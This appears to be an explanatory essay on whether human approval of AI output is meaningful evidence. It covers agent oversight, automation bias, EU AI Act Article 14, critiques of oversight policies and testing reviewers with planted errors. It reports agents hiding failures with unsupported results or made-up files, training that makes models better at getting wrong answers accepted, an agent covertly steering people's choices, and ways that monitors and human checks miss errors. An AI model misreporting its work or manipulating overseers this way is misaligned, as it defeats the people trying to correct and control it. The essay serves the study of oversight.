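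A reviewer's approval of an AI's output can be weak evidence in the same sense as a judgment about a voice. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. A correct output is then about 2.4 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. If one output in ten is wrong, about 4.5% of the approved outputs will be wrong too. The reviewer has caught 60% of the errors, but someone who reads "approved by a human expert" would probably expect fewer to remain.

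### What the checker can see

A person who gets a call from a voice clone hears only the finished voice, not how the software made it. Someone who reads a summary of a 200-page report without opening the report is in a similar position. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, much like the listening tests. An overseer can lack the relevant information, fail to notice it or misinterpret it. Good judgment can't make up for missing information, so even an excellent reader may find nothing wrong with a summary that leaves out the one paragraph that mattered.

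People who oversee AI agents often have too much to look at. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists things an overseer would have to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chooses and its exchanges with other software.

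*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Reading them all would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work, so even a reviewer with full access would have to rely on somebody's summary.

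An agent's summary of its work may be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which agents concealed failures by presenting unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they couldn't get, or making up files. A reviewer can catch some of this by checking specific claims against a log kept by separate software. If an agent reports that 40 tests passed, the log should show 40 tests running and passing.

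### Learning what people accept

Fraudsters can keep only their most convincing voice clones, and training a model can similarly select for convincing text and code. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training the models led people to accept more wrong answers without making the models much better at the tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues think that something similar could happen with agents. People who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention, which developers call "approval fatigue". If a company then trains the agent to treat each approval as a success, the agent may learn, without anyone intending it, to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The researchers present this as a possible feedback loop and don't measure it in a deployed system, so Wen's results are better evidence that training can make errors harder for people to catch.

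A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from fixed rules. A system rewarded for satisfying the checker can get better at passing only by producing more valid proofs, unless the checker has a bug.

Code falls somewhere in between. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input that nobody tested. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Passing is even weaker evidence if the agent wrote the tests, since the same misunderstanding could affect both the program and the tests.

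### A separate way to find out

A proof checker can verify the proof, which is most of a reviewer's work, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted. For example, if someone added a condition that no number can meet, the checker would accept a proof about all numbers that meet it, even though the theorem would be useless. Reading the statement closely takes skill, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. An expert's approval can be strong evidence here, because the expert has to judge only whether the statement is the intended one.

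Someone checking a summary can compare it with the original document. Suppose a summary makes 30 claims and three are wrong. A reader who checks five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 15 raises this to 89%. Checking claims can't show what the summary left out, though. To find omissions, the reader has to start from the document and check whether its main points appear in the summary.

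The pessimistic conclusion about oversight concerns people without training, tools or the chance to ask questions, so the common objection that people can have these doesn't refute it. All three can help, but their value varies. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) reports that training overseers and showing them a system's confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI system's explanation of its answer can be wrong, or can anchor the reviewer to that answer.

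A tool or question helps most when it brings in evidence that the AI system didn't produce. If a reviewer asks an agent why it deleted a file, the answer is more output from the same agent. Asking a caller about a private event is more useful because the listener already knows the answer.

People have almost no separate evidence for some decisions when they make them, because nobody can look up whether a research programme will succeed or a new product will sell. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. People might have picked some of those options anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many choices the agent changed. But it is a reason to find out what people would choose without the agent before treating their approval as an independent judgment.

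### Mistakes that nobody reports back

People who never learn that they were wrong have little reason to become more careful. How soon they find out depends on the error. Code that crashes gets someone's attention within minutes, but a security flaw may stay hidden for years. A manager who acts on a faulty summary may never discover why the decision went badly.

A good AI system is usually right, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Gaube and colleagues list missing feedback and reduced practice among the causes of lost expertise, and cite a study of doctors performing colonoscopies with AI.

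Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They doubt that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because evaluating a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their reasoning is sensible, but the evidence for a general decline is uneven. For example, they cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which doesn't measure whether those people would miss more errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial tasks, so it is uncertain how much skill overseers lose in their ordinary jobs.

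### What an approval is worth

The conclusion holds for some kinds of output and largely fails for others.

| What the person approves | What approval shows if they only read or listen | What would show more |
|---|---|---|
| A voice that might be a clone | Very little about whether it is a clone | Calling back on a saved number |
| A proof that a computer has checked | The formal statement is probably the intended theorem | For most purposes, nothing more |
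| Code that passes its tests | The code has no obvious flaw and works on the chosen inputs | Tests by someone else, using unusual inputs |
| A summary of a long document | The summary is coherent and fits what the reader already knew | Comparison with the document |
| An agent's report of its own work | The agent describes a sensible piece of work | Logs, files and a second run |

Even a weak check can catch obvious failures. Nearly everyone in the staged phone interviews noticed when a man replaced the woman, and someone glancing at a report may likewise notice that it is about the wrong company. Such a human check is worth keeping if it takes little effort and nobody mistakes it for a thorough one.

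Weak checks can also deter people. If a reviewer catches only one violation in ten, a supplier who cheats 20 times has about an 88% chance of being caught at least once. That might be enough to keep the supplier honest if they would lose the contract the first time they were caught. The same detection rate does little to stop a fraudster who makes thousands of anonymous calls and loses nothing when a listener hangs up.

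People also oversee AI by setting goals and limits, which they can do without spotting errors in its output. A manager who prevents an agent from paying more than $1,000 at a time limits the loss from any one payment, even if the manager can't recognise a false invoice. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at the leading AI companies still set the overall direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But people who set goals still need reliable information about results to know whether the system is pursuing those goals.

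Making a named person responsible can give them a reason to insist on better evidence, but it can also make them a scapegoat. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations may shift blame onto overseers who had no real power to prevent harm.

A human check fails if an impostor gives the approval. Gaube and colleagues mention that attackers can target oversight arrangements, though they don't discuss cloned voices. The fake video conference in Hong Kong shows how impostors can give a false confirmation. A company that lets managers authorise an AI agent's payments by phone could be deceived in the same way. It should require approval through an account or device that a caller can't imitate.

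### What European law expects

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

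None of this is binding yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review, which gives the original date as 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

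Article 14 names only one psychological bias, automation bias, and requires systems to be provided in a form that enables overseers "to remain aware of" a possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness is a modest goal, because people can know about a bias and still have it. In the courtroom experiments, a warning did not reduce listeners' bias towards answering "different speakers". That was a different bias, but the result shows why regulators shouldn't assume that a warning works. Article 14 also doesn't set a maximum error rate for overseers or require anyone to test how many wrong outputs they accept.

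The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. As with payment approvals, this helps most if they examine different evidence. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate. A wrong match can be especially harmful in those settings, so authorities that use the exemption should have good evidence that one check is enough.

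### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people generally can't perform the oversight required of them. The policies nevertheless make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

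Human involvement can even add errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, seeing the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. In *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a university news item, Green says that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

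Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but point to cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. They argue that an overseer is effective only under certain conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists these as causal power (being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control (being in a state to act on one's own judgment) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). A tired clerk who has two minutes per case and loses a bonus for working slowly would probably fail to meet at least two of these conditions.

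This reply weakens a blanket claim that oversight can't work, but it doesn't refute most of Green's case. A policy that only requires a human reviewer doesn't ensure that any of the four conditions hold. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" because they appear to provide control but don't.

Another argument for human review is that people affected by a decision deserve a person who can hear their objections, even if that person isn't especially accurate. This is a good reason to offer an appeal, but it doesn't justify telling the public that human review makes an algorithm safe.

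Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. That is a better rule than requiring a person in every process. It would be slow for minor uses, so it makes most sense where a mistake could take away someone's freedom or income, or damage their health.

### How to measure a human check

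An organisation that relies on human approval should know how many wrong outputs its reviewers accept, which it can measure by planting known errors among real work. *Threat Image Projection*, from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes how the agency's software adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of carry-on bags to test its officers and keep them attentive. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues say many airports use this method to measure how well screeners detect threats. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test their reviewers in a similar way, for example with deliberately insecure code. They found no published test of this kind on the people who review the work of these companies' agents.

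The test should also include correct cases, to measure false alarms as well as misses. It needs enough cases to estimate the miss rate precisely. If a reviewer catches all of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate still extends to about 17%. They would have to catch about 370 in a row to lower that limit to 1%. Pooling results from a team makes it practical to test that many cases, but a good average can hide one careless reviewer.

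The planted errors should be as hard to find as real ones, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what the missed errors look like. Reviewers may also try harder if they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect these tests to overstate how well they perform in everyday work.

Human reviewers' accuracy should be measured separately, even when software helps them. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 95% of errors and people catch 20% of the rest. Together they miss only 4%. But if the monitor breaks down, or can't detect a new type of error, the reviewers may miss 80%.

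How often reviewers overrule the AI is a poor substitute for these tests, because a low rate could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* both suggest asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's, which gives a better idea of whether they are judging independently. The latter also recommends auditing a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI. Each audit should check what evidence the reviewer used besides the AI's own account.

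Reviewers should learn promptly which errors they missed, and organisations should use the results to change training, workloads or the AI system itself. Incomplete records can prevent this. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016) documented airports that had not reported their data from the image tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well.

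Planted errors can't reveal a type of mistake that nobody thought to plant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking defects found later, recording how serious they were, how long they took to find and what kind of human review the work had received. If reviewed work has as many serious defects as similar unreviewed work, the review is probably achieving little. The comparison has to account for risk, because organisations tend to send their riskiest work for review.

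The speed of a human check also matters. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A bank would need a much faster response to stop a fraudulent transfer.

Nobody can use planted errors to test a person's judgment on decisions such as choosing a long-term research strategy, because experts don't agree on what would count as an error. A person may still be the right one to decide, but an organisation can't give an error rate for that judgment and shouldn't count it as a tested safeguard.
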